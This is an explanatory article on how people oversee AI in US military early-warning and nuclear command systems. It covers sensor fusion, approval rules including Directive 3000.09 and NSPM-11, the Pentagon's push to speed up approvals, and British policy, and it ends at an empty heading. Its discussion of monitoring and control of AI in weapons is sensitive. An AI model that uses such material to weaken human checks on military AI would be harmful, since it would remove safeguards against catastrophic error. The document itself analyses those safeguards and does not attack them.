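# Human oversight of AI in military command and early-warning systems

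## Where AI sits in warning and command systems

Human oversight of military AI means the rules, offices and working practices through which people decide what software may do in war, monitor it while it runs and answer for the results. Oversight is hardest in conventional targeting and in nuclear warning and command. Armed forces already use AI in choosing targets for conventional weapons. AI has arrived more slowly in the systems that detect a nuclear attack and transmit orders to respond, where nobody can undo a mistake.

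An early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and staff that detect a missile attack and report it to national leaders. It is part of nuclear command and control, which comprises the people, procedures, warning systems and communications through which leaders order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. American documents often call this NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, cite estimates that the American version contains more than 200 separate ground, space and airborne systems. Much of it dates from the Cold War, and most of it carries conventional military traffic as well as nuclear. Russia's network is similarly old and sprawling. China's is simpler and has less old hardware to adapt, while India and Pakistan have few command hubs and keep them close to the political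 centre.

Most of the public record is American, and even there much is secret, including the directives under which the Pentagon certifies nuclear command systems. The lack of public information about Russia or China is not evidence of restraint.

### From launch to conference

In *On the Precipice*, a study of American nuclear command, Hays (2026) expects the first indication of an intercontinental missile fired at the United States across the Arctic to come from the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), a group of satellites that detect heat from rocket motors. The satellites send their readings to the ground, where software separates rocket plumes from background clutter and passes the likely tracks to duty crews. The unit responsible is Mission Delta 4, at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado. According to Space Operations Command, it works with three constellations of infrared satellites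 and two types of ground radar.

As a missile climbs, it comes into view of ground-based radars. Sites at Clear in Alaska, Pituffik in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain cover the shortest flight paths, which cross the pole. Others in California and Massachusetts scan for missiles launched from submarines. The duty staff then have to judge whether the radar and satellite tracks belong to the same object, and where it is going.

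If the signs look credible, a series of conference calls begins. In Hays's account, participants assess the warning data in the first calls, hold a missile attack conference once the evidence of a launch grows stronger, and oversee the sending of orders in a final conference. Secure lines connect the President, the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's command centre and US Strategic Command, which directs the nuclear forces. Every call follows a script so that nobody skips a check or records a decision incorrectly. Only the President can order nuclear use. He proves his identity with codes from a card and selects from prepared options. The command centre turns his choice into a short encrypted message, which the missile, submarine and bomber crews verify before acting on it.

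All of these steps have to fit into very little time. Hays puts the warning of an intercontinental attack at as little as 15 to 30 minutes, and at only minutes for regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic missiles. He does not divide this total among the steps, so the breakdown here is invented. Suppose that, out of 30 minutes, radar confirmation of the satellite's detection takes ten, duty staff need five to assess the tracks and get leaders on the line, and sending and carrying out an order takes the last five. The President then has ten minutes to hear the briefing and decide. If the total is 15 minutes, confirmation and assessment alone use all of it, so each step has to be shortened or dropped.

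The deadline applies only if leaders want to launch before the attack lands. The United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would launch on warning, after the first detonations or after absorbing the whole strike. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, also points out that leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate in slower crises. He is wary of portraying nuclear use as always one dramatic decision made under time pressure.

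### Why the warning needs two kinds of sensor

American practice requires independent sources that measure different physical things before anyone treats a warning as reliable, a principle called "dual phenomenology". A missile shows up on both infrared satellites, which measure heat, and radar, which measures the echo of a radio pulse from a solid object. Sunlight glinting off a cloud can look like a rocket plume in satellite data, but it gives the radar nothing to track. Orbiting debris returns a radar echo, but there is no launch heat for the satellite to detect.

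Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree reduces the risk of a false alarm. If each kind produces a convincing false alarm in one hour out of 10,000, and the causes are unrelated, the chance that both do so in the same hour is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100 million. (These rates are made up; the real ones are not public.) The calculation holds only if the causes are unrelated. If a common fault can corrupt both channels, it can cause both false alarms at once, and the probabilities can no longer simply be multiplied. This is a practical concern because technical faults have already caused several nuclear false alarms.

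New software affects that condition because it is promoted for its ability to merge data. The Space Force is replacing the ground system behind its warning satellites with one called FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution). Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, an article from the service's own press office, quotes an officer on the plan to match SBIRS detections with ground radar data. Done well, this saves minutes and catches mismatches that a tired crew would miss. But if one program combines both inputs into a single track with a single confidence score, the crew has one source instead of two and cannot tell an error in the program from agreement between the sensors. The obvious remedy is to show the crew the separate readings alongside the merged one.

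The Pentagon is adding many cheaper satellites in lower orbits, which can follow a manoeuvring missile for longer. The older system, SBIRS, has passed the formal certification for nuclear use, and Hays thinks its data alone might be enough to wake the President. He asks how much weight officers should give to data from newer satellites that have not been certified, but does not claim to have an answer.

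### Always when ordered, never otherwise

These arrangements serve a requirement that American planners call the always/never rule. Nuclear weapons must always work when the President orders their use ("positive control") and must never work without that order ("negative control"). Deterrence depends on positive control, because an enemy who believes a surprise attack could prevent retaliation has a reason to strike.

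The measures that help an order get through conflict with those that prevent unauthorised use. Spare command posts, airborne relays and short procedures make it more likely that an order arrives, but they also add points at which something could go wrong. Locks and double checks slow down authorised use as well as preventing unauthorised use, and the designers deliberately accepted some of that delay. Most American nuclear weapons carry permissive action links, electronic locks that open only to an authenticated code. Two people must confirm each critical step, and no one person holds enough information to complete it. Hays observes that this delay leaves room for a last human check, which is hard to reconcile with software designed for speed.

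Warning software has a smaller version of the same conflict. If engineers lower a detector's threshold, it catches fainter launches but raises more false alarms, and if they raise the threshold, the reverse happens. A missed launch threatens the "always" requirement, while a false alarm threatens the "never" requirement. To reduce both errors at once, engineers need better sensors or a better way of telling missiles from everything else. The second need is the strongest technical case for using AI in warning.

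### Four kinds of software under one name

Public argument about AI in nuclear systems goes wrong mostly because "AI" covers programs that have little in common. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, distinguishes three types: classic rule-based programs, machine learning and generative models. Agents belong in a fourth category because they take actions as well as answer questions.

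In **fixed-rule automation**, a programmer writes the rule, such as raising a flag if a signal exceeds a set level for a set time. Nuclear warning has depended on such programs from the start, and nobody seriously disputes their use. In the 1950s the American air-defence network SAGE used large computers to process radar data and guide interceptions. The first missile-warning radars filtered their returns automatically, and by the 1970s warning satellites relied on automatic recognition of rocket plumes. The workshop found that the United States still uses "classic AI" at several points in its nuclear forces, for instance to combine data from multiple command centres for early warning.

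In **narrow machine learning**, engineers supply examples and the program derives its own rule for one task, such as telling missiles from other objects. The rule is stored in a large set of numerical weights, so no one can simply read it off. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software of this type that Northrop Grumman, a defence contractor, was developing for the Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, and is meant to reduce false tracks.

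Whether machine learning already runs in operational warning is harder to establish. On 23 September 2025, the 11th Space Warning Squadron accepted new FORGE processing software from SciTec. *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system* (Oxford, 2025) quotes a company executive who claimed "AI/ML throughout the stack" and a dramatic rise in sensitivity. He gave no false-alarm rate, without which the sensitivity claim is hard to evaluate. Space Operations Command and Space Systems Command both announced the delivery, and neither mentioned AI. Some machine learning is probably present, but vendors have good reason to advertise it, so how much it does remains unclear.

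The squadron that took delivery, the 11th, works on regional missile events. The 2nd Space Warning Squadron watches for a nuclear attack on the United States, and Sodders expected FORGE to support it by early 2027. Breaking Defense's *Space Force FORGEing ahead with missile warning ground system* (2025) cites the programme's manager as saying that FORGE will fully replace the old ground system for strategic warning once its separate command-and-control software, which steers the satellites, is finished and in service. If SciTec's description is right and the software delivered to the 11th carries over, machine learning will enter the most sensitive part of American warning through a routine upgrade, without a separate decision about "AI in nuclear command".

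AI use is much further along in conventional targeting. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, uses AI to search drone and satellite footage for objects of interest. Military leaders credit it with greatly shortening the time from finding a target to striking it, though the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, considers many claims about such technology untested.

**Generative models**, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, produce text, code or images on request. The workshop could not establish whether the United States is considering them for nuclear command. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI is already underway, citing agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic work with the American nuclear weapons laboratories. These agreements are weak evidence, because the laboratories do research and look after warheads but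 do not detect attacks or transmit orders.

The direction of AI use is clearer in conventional operations. Analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and that it used AI for analysis and planning in the 2026 war against Iran. They think nuclear uses are "taking a back seat", apart from work such as cybersecurity for nuclear networks. Accounts of the Iran campaign tend to refer to "AI" in general, so it is hard to tell how much generative models contributed and how much older image recognition did.

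**Agents.** An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. It can search a database, run a program or send a message, then choose its next step based on the result. There is little evidence that the American military uses agents. The newsletter NatSecPulse's *Defense Tech Signal* (2026) reported in March that Pentagon staff may build their own assistants with an agent designer linked to Google's Gemini. That suggests office work, and there is no public evidence that agents are used in missile warning or nuclear command. Shanahan expects armed forces to adopt agents eventually and regards them as an enormous risk to nuclear operations, because enforcing limits on what an agent does is far harder than giving it a task.

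The four types help explain an apparent contradiction. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Seven months earlier, participants in the workshop had agreed that AI was already in parts of them, mainly early warning and signal processing. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command "will use" AI to speed up human decisions, a statement that Shanahan quotes. Shanahan's claim cannot be right if "AI" includes rule-based programs and "nuclear command" includes warning. The public evidence still supports it if he means newer models in the formal process by which a president decides.

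Planned uses of AI in warning and command systems go further than current ones. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, published *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request for AI tools that would merge video, satellite imagery, radar feeds and classified reports into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. The unit wants results on screen within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) covers the request alongside recent missile-defence partnerships between arms makers and AI firms. The Air Force also wants an AI interface to maintenance data on its Minuteman III missiles. TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years* describes that data as scattered over some 60 disconnected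 systems. The interface would be useful and fairly harmless, as it would play no part in warning or orders.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* makes a more serious allegation. It argues from contracts and commanders' remarks that AI is entering the systems that predict a nuclear launch before it happens, and that such predictions could tempt leaders to strike first. This evidence shows interest in the technology, but not that a working system feeds such predictions to a president.

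AI can also influence nuclear decisions without being part of a nuclear programme. For example, an intelligence analyst might use a language model to summarise reports on an adversary's troop movements. The summary goes into an assessment, the assessment goes into a briefing, and the briefing affects how officers interpret an ambiguous radar track a week later. Those officers may not know that a model was involved. Shanahan considers this kind of indirect influence almost certain, and he wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options.

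### In, on and out of the loop

Officials usually describe human control by a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting.

With a human *in* the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. A permissive action link, for example, keeps a weapon locked until people supply the code. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In its automatic mode, the US Navy's Phalanx gun finds and fires at incoming missiles, but a sailor can order it to hold fire. A human *out of* the loop has no chance to approve or stop the individual act. Israel's Harpy drone circles an area, homes in on any enemy radar that switches on and destroys it without human approval.

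It is doubtful that the Soviet system Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", belongs in the last group, where people often put it. Perimeter was meant to make retaliation possible after a strike had killed the leadership, but in most published accounts a few duty officers in a bunker take the final step. Former American officials still bring the system up, as in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*.

Whether a human is in, on or out of the loop depends on how people have connected the system, so the same program can be used in any of the three arrangements. In its request, the Defense Innovation Unit asks for alerts that can support an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop or "automated workflows", and for outputs both for people at screens and for other machines. A commander could move such a tool from the first arrangement to the third by changing a setting and a connection, without changing the model.

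The labels also don't indicate how much the person knows. Much military AI is decision-support software, which ranks, summarises or recommends but does not itself use force. A president who alone can order a launch is in the loop. But if software has already filtered the tracks, merged the sensor data and scored the threat, he is approving or rejecting an assessment that he had no part in making and has only a few minutes to question.

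Oversight therefore involves three separate questions: who decides whether a particular AI may enter a particular system; what it may read, change or trigger once it is there; and what people do with its output, especially when they are short of time. All three need good answers, because an official can approve a tool properly and still give it far too much access, and a tightly confined tool can still mislead the officer who reads its output. In practice, approval comes first because software may not run on a military network until an official has signed off on it.

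## Who authorises an AI's access

An authorisation to operate is a named official's signed acceptance of the security risk of running a system on a government network. That person, the authorising official, can also withdraw it. The authorisation allows software onto the network, but other people decide which secrets it may read, whether its answers are accurate and whether a commander should rely on them. When a company announces that the Pentagon has "authorised" its model, it could therefore mean any of several approvals.

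At least six approvals can matter for AI in American command and warning systems.

| Approval | Who gives it | Evidence | Possible limits | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation to operate | The authorising official for the system or network | Security plan, independent assessment, list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them | Testing only, an expiry date, no outside connections | It expires or the official withdraws it |
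| Access to classified data | Security officials clear people and companies; whoever controls the data decides who needs it | Background investigation, non-disclosure agreement, a work reason | Level of secrecy, named subjects, reading only | Officials suspend the clearance or the data's owner cuts access |
| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | Three senior Pentagon officials, at two stages | Design, tests, operator training, legal review | Particular missions, targets and surroundings | It stops applying if the weapon changes substantially |
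| Nuclear certification | The service that owns the equipment, through its nuclear safety and engineering offices | Analysis and tests showing that the equipment works when ordered and cannot contribute to unauthorised use | Named versions, configurations and uses | The service decertifies the equipment, or an unapproved change voids the certification |
| Entry to a base | The installation commander | Identity, background check, reason for the visit | Escort, hours, areas | The commander cancels the pass or bars the visitor |
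| Use in operations | The commander of the unit or operation | Test results, a trained crew, the other approvals | Permitted tasks and circumstances | The commander orders the crew to stop |

These are the usual arrangements, but details differ between services. The nuclear row is the least certain because the Pentagon's directives for certifying nuclear command systems are secret, although the Air Force publishes instructions for certifying equipment used with nuclear weapons.

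### An assistant for a warning centre

In this invented example, the commander of a missile-warning centre wants an assistant built on a commercial language model. A crew member could ask it when a particular sensor last produced a false track. The assistant would search duty logs, maintenance records and intelligence reports, then write an answer. It could not change a track or send a warning.

The model first has to be available on a classified network. In May 2026 the Pentagon cleared more AI companies to supply models for those networks, so the commander may have several to choose from. But that clearance does not give the assistant access to any data, and it is not a judgement that the models are suitable for missile warning.

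The authorising official for the centre's network then reads the security plan, an independent assessor's findings and the list of weaknesses still to fix. She might grant approval for twelve months, forbid connections to outside networks and require a log of every query. Since the assistant has to read records held on the warning system, the authorising official for that system must accept the connection too. Either official can later withdraw consent, for instance after a security breach.

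Neither official vouches for the assistant's answers. A security assessment checks whether an intruder could steal the data, tamper with the software or knock it offline. An assistant can pass every such check and still give a crew a wrong answer, for example that a sensor has no history of false tracks when it has produced three.

A person needs a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a work reason to read a secret document. Software cannot hold a clearance, so the owners of the data must next decide which collections the assistant may search and on whose behalf. They have good reason to be cautious, because an assistant that searches everything could show one crew member what only another may see. Refusing access has become harder since January, when the Department of War (2026) adopted an AI strategy that lets the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer direct the release of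 any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. Anyone who denies that office a data request has seven days to justify the denial to the under secretary for research and engineering.

It is unclear from the public rules how much access the assistant could have before it needed nuclear certification. If it only reads a copy of the logs over a one-way link, the certifying officials might treat it as separate equipment. If its text appears next to a live track on the crew's screen, they have more reason to examine it, because it could affect what the crew reports. The case for certification would be stronger still if the assistant were allowed to write to the track.

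Two of the supplier's engineers also need to enter the base to install servers. The installation commander, or security staff acting for him, checks who they are and why they have come, and can require an escort. Permission to enter the base does not give them the right to log in to any system.

The centre's commander decides what the crew may use the assistant for. She might allow questions about maintenance but forbid its use during a live alert. She is also best placed to ask whether it helps the crew judge warnings correctly. To answer that, she needs tests of the assistant in a warning centre, which the security and data approvals do not require.

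The assistant needs at least five signatures, from two authorising officials, at least one data owner, the installation commander and the centre's commander. Someone also has to rule on nuclear certification. The assistant does not need the senior review that the Pentagon reserves for autonomous weapons, even though what it writes could affect a nuclear decision.

### Directive 3000.09, step by step

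Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012, requires that senior review. The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not specify how much judgement is appropriate or require a human in the loop. The procedure for a proposed weapon is as follows.

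1. The sponsor establishes whether the system is a weapon at all. The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities, mines or systems that are not weapons.
2. The sponsor then establishes whether the weapon is autonomous, meaning that once someone has activated it, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A weapon that engages only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous and skips the senior review. If an operator assigns a missile to a particular formation of enemy tanks, the missile is semi-autonomous. If he sends it to attack any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, because a type of target does not count as a specific group.
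3. Some autonomous weapons are exempt. A weapon that defends a crewed ship, a staffed base or a deployed uncrewed vehicle is exempt if an operator supervises it and it engages only equipment, not people. For ships and bases the attack must also be a sudden or massed one. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some jammers, are exempt as well.
4. If the weapon is not exempt, the sponsor checks whether an earlier approval already covers it.
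5. If none does, three officials must approve it before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design leaves room for human judgement and keeps each attack within the intended time and area, that there are adequate test plans, and that lawyers have made a preliminary review.
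6. Three officials must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. This time they look for results as well as plans: completed tests, trained operators, controls that a trained person can understand, a full legal review and a way to monitor changes that might cause failures.
7. In urgent military need, any of these four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. Congress requires the Pentagon to report waivers.

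Phalanx, the ship's gun described earlier, falls under the exemption for weapons that defend crewed ships. An American version of the Harpy drone would need both reviews because it chooses its own radar targets and isn't a defensive weapon. Exempt weapons must still follow ordinary purchasing rules and meet the directive's requirements for testing and legal review.

The second review applies only to fielding, which the directive defines as operational use, not tests, exercises or experiments. A unit can therefore try out an autonomous weapon before the three officials approve it for fielding. The boundary between experiments and operational use matters more now than in 2023 because the January strategy calls for "continuous field experimentation".

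An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved, but the directive sets no threshold. A programme office that replaces a weapon's AI model every few months has to decide each time whether the new model differs enough to need a review. A working group of staff from the relevant offices will advise only if the service asks.

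The directive contains no procedure for revoking an approval outright. It relies on combatant commanders, the senior officers who direct operations in a region or specialised field, to use each weapon only as its designers, testers and reviewers intended. If they modify an exempt weapon so that it loses its exemption, they may not use it without the senior review.

### Why decision support falls outside

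Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, so it does not apply to a program that ranks targets on a headquarters screen. Treating the program as part of a weapon would add some testing requirements but would not require review by the three senior officials. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from that review, and its definition of them expressly includes functions that find potential targets, point them out to operators and put selected targets in order, as long as an operator makes the selection.

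Suppose one system chooses and attacks a single radar without human approval, while another proposes 300 targets a day, which officers approve after a few seconds each. The directive requires two senior reviews for the first system but none for the second, even though the second system's errors could lead to many more mistaken strikes. The operator's selection is meant to be the safeguard, which is reasonable when the operator has time and independent information.

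The directive's 2023 text requires that AI in weapons be rigorously tested for robustness and checked to ensure that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms, although it leaves the methods to other guidance. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the directive as lacking specific testing protocols for AI, which is fair for AI outside weapons.

The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would order the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". The directive would then cover some of the software that influences strikes without being part of a weapon. Whether it would cover the warning-centre assistant depends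 on how the final text defines planning.

Changes in doctrine may also move the boundary between support and autonomy. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which draws on a Bloomberg report. A chapter on the future describes AI that initiates actions while people monitor it, and suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. A weapon used this way would be autonomous under Directive 3000.09 and would need the senior review unless exempt. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing present practice, so the reply need not contradict a chapter about the future.

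### The revision due in September

President Trump ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09 on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, and called for annual reviews after that.

Three months after the deadline, there was still no public sign of a new text. Hegseth may have missed the date, or he may have signed a version that the Pentagon has not released. The second explanation is plausible because the Pentagon did not publish its new targeting doctrine either, and NSPM-11 provided for a classified annex. Nobody outside government can yet establish whether the revision exists or what it changes.

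The revised directive has to respect the chain of command and fit the four aims Trump set for national security agencies in NSPM-11: to adopt AI faster, to adapt commercial and open-source products to their needs, to make sure the systems are reliable and controllable, and to keep commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use. In the memorandum, "controllability" means the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action as needed. A weapon with a human on the loop would meet that definition, so NSPM-11 does not by itself require human approval of each strike.

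Shanahan, the retired general, told Breaking Defense he thought 90 days was enough if officials made only modest changes, such as accounting for the AI developed since early 2023. He doubted that they could do a sweeping overhaul properly in that time. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also favours updating the definitions over replacing them. Democratic senators worry more about the administration's intentions. Ruben Gallego of Arizona told NOTUS he feared the Pentagon would put new policy into effect before thinking through the consequences.

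On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities" to bring drones and robots into use across the armed forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's organisers want it to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027 and told colleagues that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not legislate. The 2023 directive lists the military departments, Special Operations Command and the Pentagon's agencies as the bodies that must submit weapons for senior review. If the new command develops its own weapons, the drafters would also have to add it to that list, or the directive would leave its duties unclear.

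Another part of NSPM-11 matters more for the warning-centre assistant. Trump gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office the same 90 days to write a policy for governing AI in all national security systems, whether or not they are weapons. That policy could create the AI-specific approval that the assistant now lacks. Until then there is a gap, because NSPM-11 rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on the subject, NSM-25, and the guidance under it. That guidance had banned some uses of AI and required agencies to assess the risks of others, and NSPM-11 contains no comparable list.

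The memorandum set a second group of deadlines at 120 days, or 3 October. By then agencies were to speed up purchasing so that staff get the newest models quickly, write a joint strategy for managing AI risk, create a training course and submit standard methods for testing AI. The memorandum does not require agencies to have the test methods in place before they speed up purchasing.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) justifies the memorandum by citing "surging demand" for AI and presents clear lines of accountability as one of the memorandum's aims. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out that this accountability lies within the military chain of command, not with an outside regulator. It also connects the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic to the memorandum's instruction to end contracts with companies that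 repeatedly restrict government use. The privacy group EPIC is harsher, and its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the references to civil liberties as lip service.

### Deadlines for those who approve

The January strategy was the clearest statement of the Pentagon's new priorities. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted suppliers' latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he made the ability to meet that deadline a primary criterion for buying them. One of the strategy's seven leading projects, Agent Network, is to develop and test agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another would give three million staff access to commercial models at every classification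 level.

Hegseth listed authorisations to operate, testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials should remove. He asked for quick reciprocity, meaning that one authorising official accepts another's approval without repeating the work. He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he called the board a "SWAT team" that could take obstacles to the deputy secretary.

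The board's power to waive non-statutory requirements extends, on paper, to the senior review required by Directive 3000.09, which is Pentagon policy and not a statute. The directive reserves the power to waive that review for the deputy secretary, and there is no public evidence that the board has tried to do so. The arrangement also puts the under secretary for research and engineering in an awkward position, because he runs the board and is one of the three people who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. His office now also includes the staff who promote responsible AI.

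Counter-drone equipment shows how the approach works in practice. On 28 September Hegseth signed a memo on systems that detect or stop drones over American forces and bases. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* sets out the main changes:

- If tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while others finish the long-term paperwork.
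- If another service or federal agency has already approved a component, a use or a test result, officials must use its documents to speed up their own decision.
- Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change has created new risk.
- Lawyers should finish weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need.
- An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the joint counter-drone task force. If an official has not answered after 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office.

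The Pentagon also gave itself 30 days to create a single process for counter-drone authorisations to operate. It hopes this will cut the wait for tested systems from months to weeks or days. Its announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*, adds that the memo does not change the rules for using the equipment in operations or permit any breach of law or safety.

Hegseth issued a corrected version of the guidance on 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The correction mostly concerned lawyers. It sends completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser, and it removes a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with a deputy general counsel. The Pentagon did not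 immediately explain why. The change may be clerical, but legal reviews now pass through the organisation whose job is to get the equipment into use.

Many of these weapons never needed the senior review. For example, the directive exempts a gun that defends a staffed base by shooting down drones, provided an operator supervises it and the attack is sudden or massed. The ordinary reviews that the memo shortens are therefore the main checks on such a weapon before troops use it.

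The rules have not loosened everywhere. Since 8 September a new instruction has governed how the Pentagon's programmers use AI. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, they may use only AI services that have passed formal cybersecurity approval and allow the department to audit their use. A person must review any AI-generated change to software that is critical for safety or security, and teams must record which models they used. The instruction also covers national security systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. If programmers wrote part of the warning-centre assistant with AI, these rules would apply to that code but not to the answers the finished assistant gives the crew.

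### Is faster approval safe?

Slow approval does have drawbacks. Suppose it takes nine months and the supplier releases a better model every four months. A model released in January reaches the crew in October, still with any flaws that the supplier fixed in the two models released since. Repeated reviews of identical equipment also take up time that assessors could spend examining something new. Delay is a particular problem with drones, which are already flying over bases. A spokesperson for the task force told Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, that it would not accept slow bureaucracy against a fast-moving threat.

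This argument is convincing when the equipment, its use and the threat are unchanged. The counter-drone memo includes that condition for safety reviews, where the system and the use must match. The January strategy includes no such condition in its call for reciprocity in authorisations to operate. If the configuration is the same, an authorisation from another base is good evidence that an assistant is secure, but it gives little reason to think that an assistant which summarises supply records well can also summarise conflicting radar reports.

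Frequent updates make this worse. Suppose the warning-centre commander approves her AI assistant in March and the supplier replaces the underlying model in May. The network's authorising official may accept the change under the existing authorisation. The data owners and the commander may not learn of it, because the screen looks the same. But the new model may make different mistakes, so what the crew learned about when to distrust the old one may no longer apply.

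The Pentagon's capacity for checking AI also appears to have fallen behind its plans. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on the Pentagon's "responsible AI" programme. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts in February, and officials did not expect to fill the rest during a reorganisation, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Of 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan, 29 were incomplete in April. A council meant to help parts of the department share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter.

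GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets and support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six officials had identified risks in operational use, four said their project's requirements did not align with the responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment.

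Ten projects out of more than 300 make a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The six officials who found risks may have looked harder than the others. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because fast approval relies on someone catching problems afterwards. An interim approval is a sensible compromise if a named person monitors the system and can withdraw it. Without monitoring, it amounts to a full approval based on less evidence. The principles date from a 2021 memo, and GAO's Alissa Czyz, who led the review, noted that a memo has less force than a department instruction.

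### How Britain does it

Britain's Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It applies to AI throughout British defence, including software that is not part of a weapon. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. Project teams must assess the ethical risks and keep the assessment up to date throughout the system's life. The most serious risks go up to senior officials or ministers.

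A British version of the warning-centre assistant would therefore need an assessment of the AI itself as well as a security approval. American policy encourages a similar assessment through its responsible-AI principles, but formal senior review depends on whether the system is an autonomous weapon. For those weapons, the American directive is more specific than JSP 936 because it states which officials must approve them and at which two points. JSP 936 is also only policy, which the ministry can rewrite, and there is little public evidence of how closely British units follow it.

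Both sets of rules can apply to a single warning. The Royal Air Force runs the radar at Fylingdales and shares its data with the United States. Software that British officials assessed under JSP 936 could therefore help produce a track that an American crew under a different chain of command has to judge.

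## The chain of command and who answers for the outcome

When an American warning crew receives a track from Fylingdales, it reports the track up a chain of command. In NSPM-11, the White House defines that chain as the "properly designated succession of individuals" through which authority, direction and control pass in pursuit of a lawful objective. Because the definition specifies individuals, people in the chain can use an AI, but the AI cannot be part of the chain itself. The objective must also be lawful. An order to commit a crime carries no authority, and the person who receives it has to refuse.

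The definition explains how authority passes down the chain of command but gives little guidance on who is to blame for a bad outcome. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads at every level of command accountable for meeting "these obligations". The obligations listed just before that phrase concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. They don't cover a strike on the wrong building, so the rules that apply after such a strike come from older law.

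Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) objects that accountability through a chain of command works only if the people enforcing it believe the rules bind them, and doubts that this administration believes that. The objection applies to any organisation that polices itself, with or without AI. It has some force here because the memorandum gives outsiders no right they could enforce in court.

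### Two lines of authority

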